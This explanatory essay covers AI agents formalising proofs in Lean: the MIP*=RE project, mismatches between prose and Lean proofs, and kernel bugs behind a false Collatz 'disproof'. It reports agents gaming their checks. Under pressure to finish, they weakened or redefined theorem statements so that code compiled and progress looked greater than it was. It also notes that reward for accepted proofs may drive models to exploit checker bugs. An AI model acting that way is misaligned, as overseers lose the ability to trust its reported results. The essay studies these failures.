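In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate a proof of about a hundred pages into Lean. MIP* = RE, a result in quantum complexity theory, concerns a checker with limited computing power who questions two provers that share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. The checker can verify any "yes" answer that a computer program could eventually confirm, even if no program can decide the question in general.

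The theorem they formalised concerns a random spot check related to the consistency tests in a PCP. A referee asks two provers for values of a polynomial at a random point or along a random line, and compares their answers. Provers who pass with high probability must, by the theorem, be using something close to an actual polynomial. An error in the analysis of an earlier version of this test had already affected several results, including the original proof of MIP* = RE.

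The project produced 25 notes on places where the formal and published proofs disagreed. Some came from mistakes in the formalisation, but others were errors in the published text:

- The theorem required a parameter k to be at least md, where m is the number of variables and d limits the polynomial's degree. A later stage of the proof needs k to be at least 400md. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a typographical error.
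- The printed conditions also allowed k to be zero when d was zero, and the formal theorem excludes this.
- One step carried an error bound forward unchanged, although the result it cited adds a further term.
- Another bound left out a small term, which raises one of its coefficients from the printed 40 to 42.

The conclusion survived with the two corrected conditions. The agents also later proved a stronger version of the error bound.

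Random inspection would probably have missed the factor of 400. The condition looks harmless until a reader compares it with the later stage that depends on it, and a small sample rarely includes both. The kernel finds such conflicts because it doesn't let the later stage use an unproved condition.

The work took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of Lean, all written by AI agents under human supervision. The review process produced 21,651 comments and reports. Newer models then formalised a second component of the MIP* = RE proof in about 300 hours, using 13.7 billion tokens (word fragments). Thomas Vidick has since built on the first library to complete a verified proof of the whole result.

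### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

The kernel checks a proof against its formal statement but can't check whether that statement means what the author claims. Lu and colleagues found that agents under pressure to finish a proof sometimes changed the statement. One lemma required the agents to construct a measurement close to a given one. A trivial object in an unrelated space satisfied an early version, so the code compiled but was useless for the next stage. In another case, the paper stated that two formulas were equal, and an agent defined the first as the second, which made the equation true by definition.

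These changes made the project look more complete than it was. On 29 April 2026, only one "sorry" remained, on the main theorem, but the project's own records listed 114 of its 283 target statements as not fully formalised. When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of unfinished proofs rose to ten. A mathematician who had co-written the original paper then helped audit the final theorem and every definition it relied on.

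That audit shows that people still have to read every definition. Formalisation means they do not have to read the proof, but a single wrong definition can change what the theorem means, and a random sample of the definitions could miss it. The definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

A certificate also doesn't establish that the accompanying article is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The proof factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. A reader who saw only that the Lean code compiled might have trusted the wrong factorisation.

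Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. One bound in the article uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. For another bound, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. They explain that revising code until Lean accepts it doesn't require an AI system to keep the original argument, and encourages it to replace the argument if it is wrong.

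They do not claim that the article itself is mistaken. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Any difference between the proofs matters most to someone who wants to reuse part of the article. A mathematician who needs only the main theorem can rely on the certificate once someone has checked the formal statement, but one who borrows the four-derivative bound has to check that bound separately.

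Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate all mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is in general harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This result concerns the worst case, so people can still check a particular translation, though comparing just these two passages was slow and delicate.

### Faults in the checker

A certificate is also only as reliable as the software that issues it. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the component that checks proofs, and the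 conjecture remains open.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian reposted long excerpts from the Lean developers' account. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the code to a short proof of "False", a statement from which anything follows, and reported the bug. The developers proposed a fix within an hour. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it dropped some parameters from an auxiliary type and never checked them. An invalid expression used as one of those parameters could make the kernel accept any theorem.

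Users can guard against such faults by running a second checker written by someone else. But Kumar's code also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. The code placed an expression that the old nanoda would accept exactly where the kernel failed to check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

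The developers concluded that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date, since defeating it took two different bugs. A checker that copies the kernel's method gives less protection. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it had copied the relevant code design. Similarly, repeated readings by one AI model tend to miss the same errors.

Six days before the fix for the July Collatz bug, Lean (2026) released a correction for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug didn't affect users of comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. But in the release note for the Collatz bug, Lean (2026) warned that an attacker could exploit it even against comparator.

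Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked because of a fault in a function that extracts part of a text string.

An ordinary mathematical mistake is very unlikely to trigger the Collatz bug. Lean's normal interface catches the invalid expression, so an attacker has to use special code to send it straight to the kernel. The danger is greater when an AI system writes the code and its developers reward it for every proof that Lean accepts, because training could then favour finding such a bug over proving the theorem.
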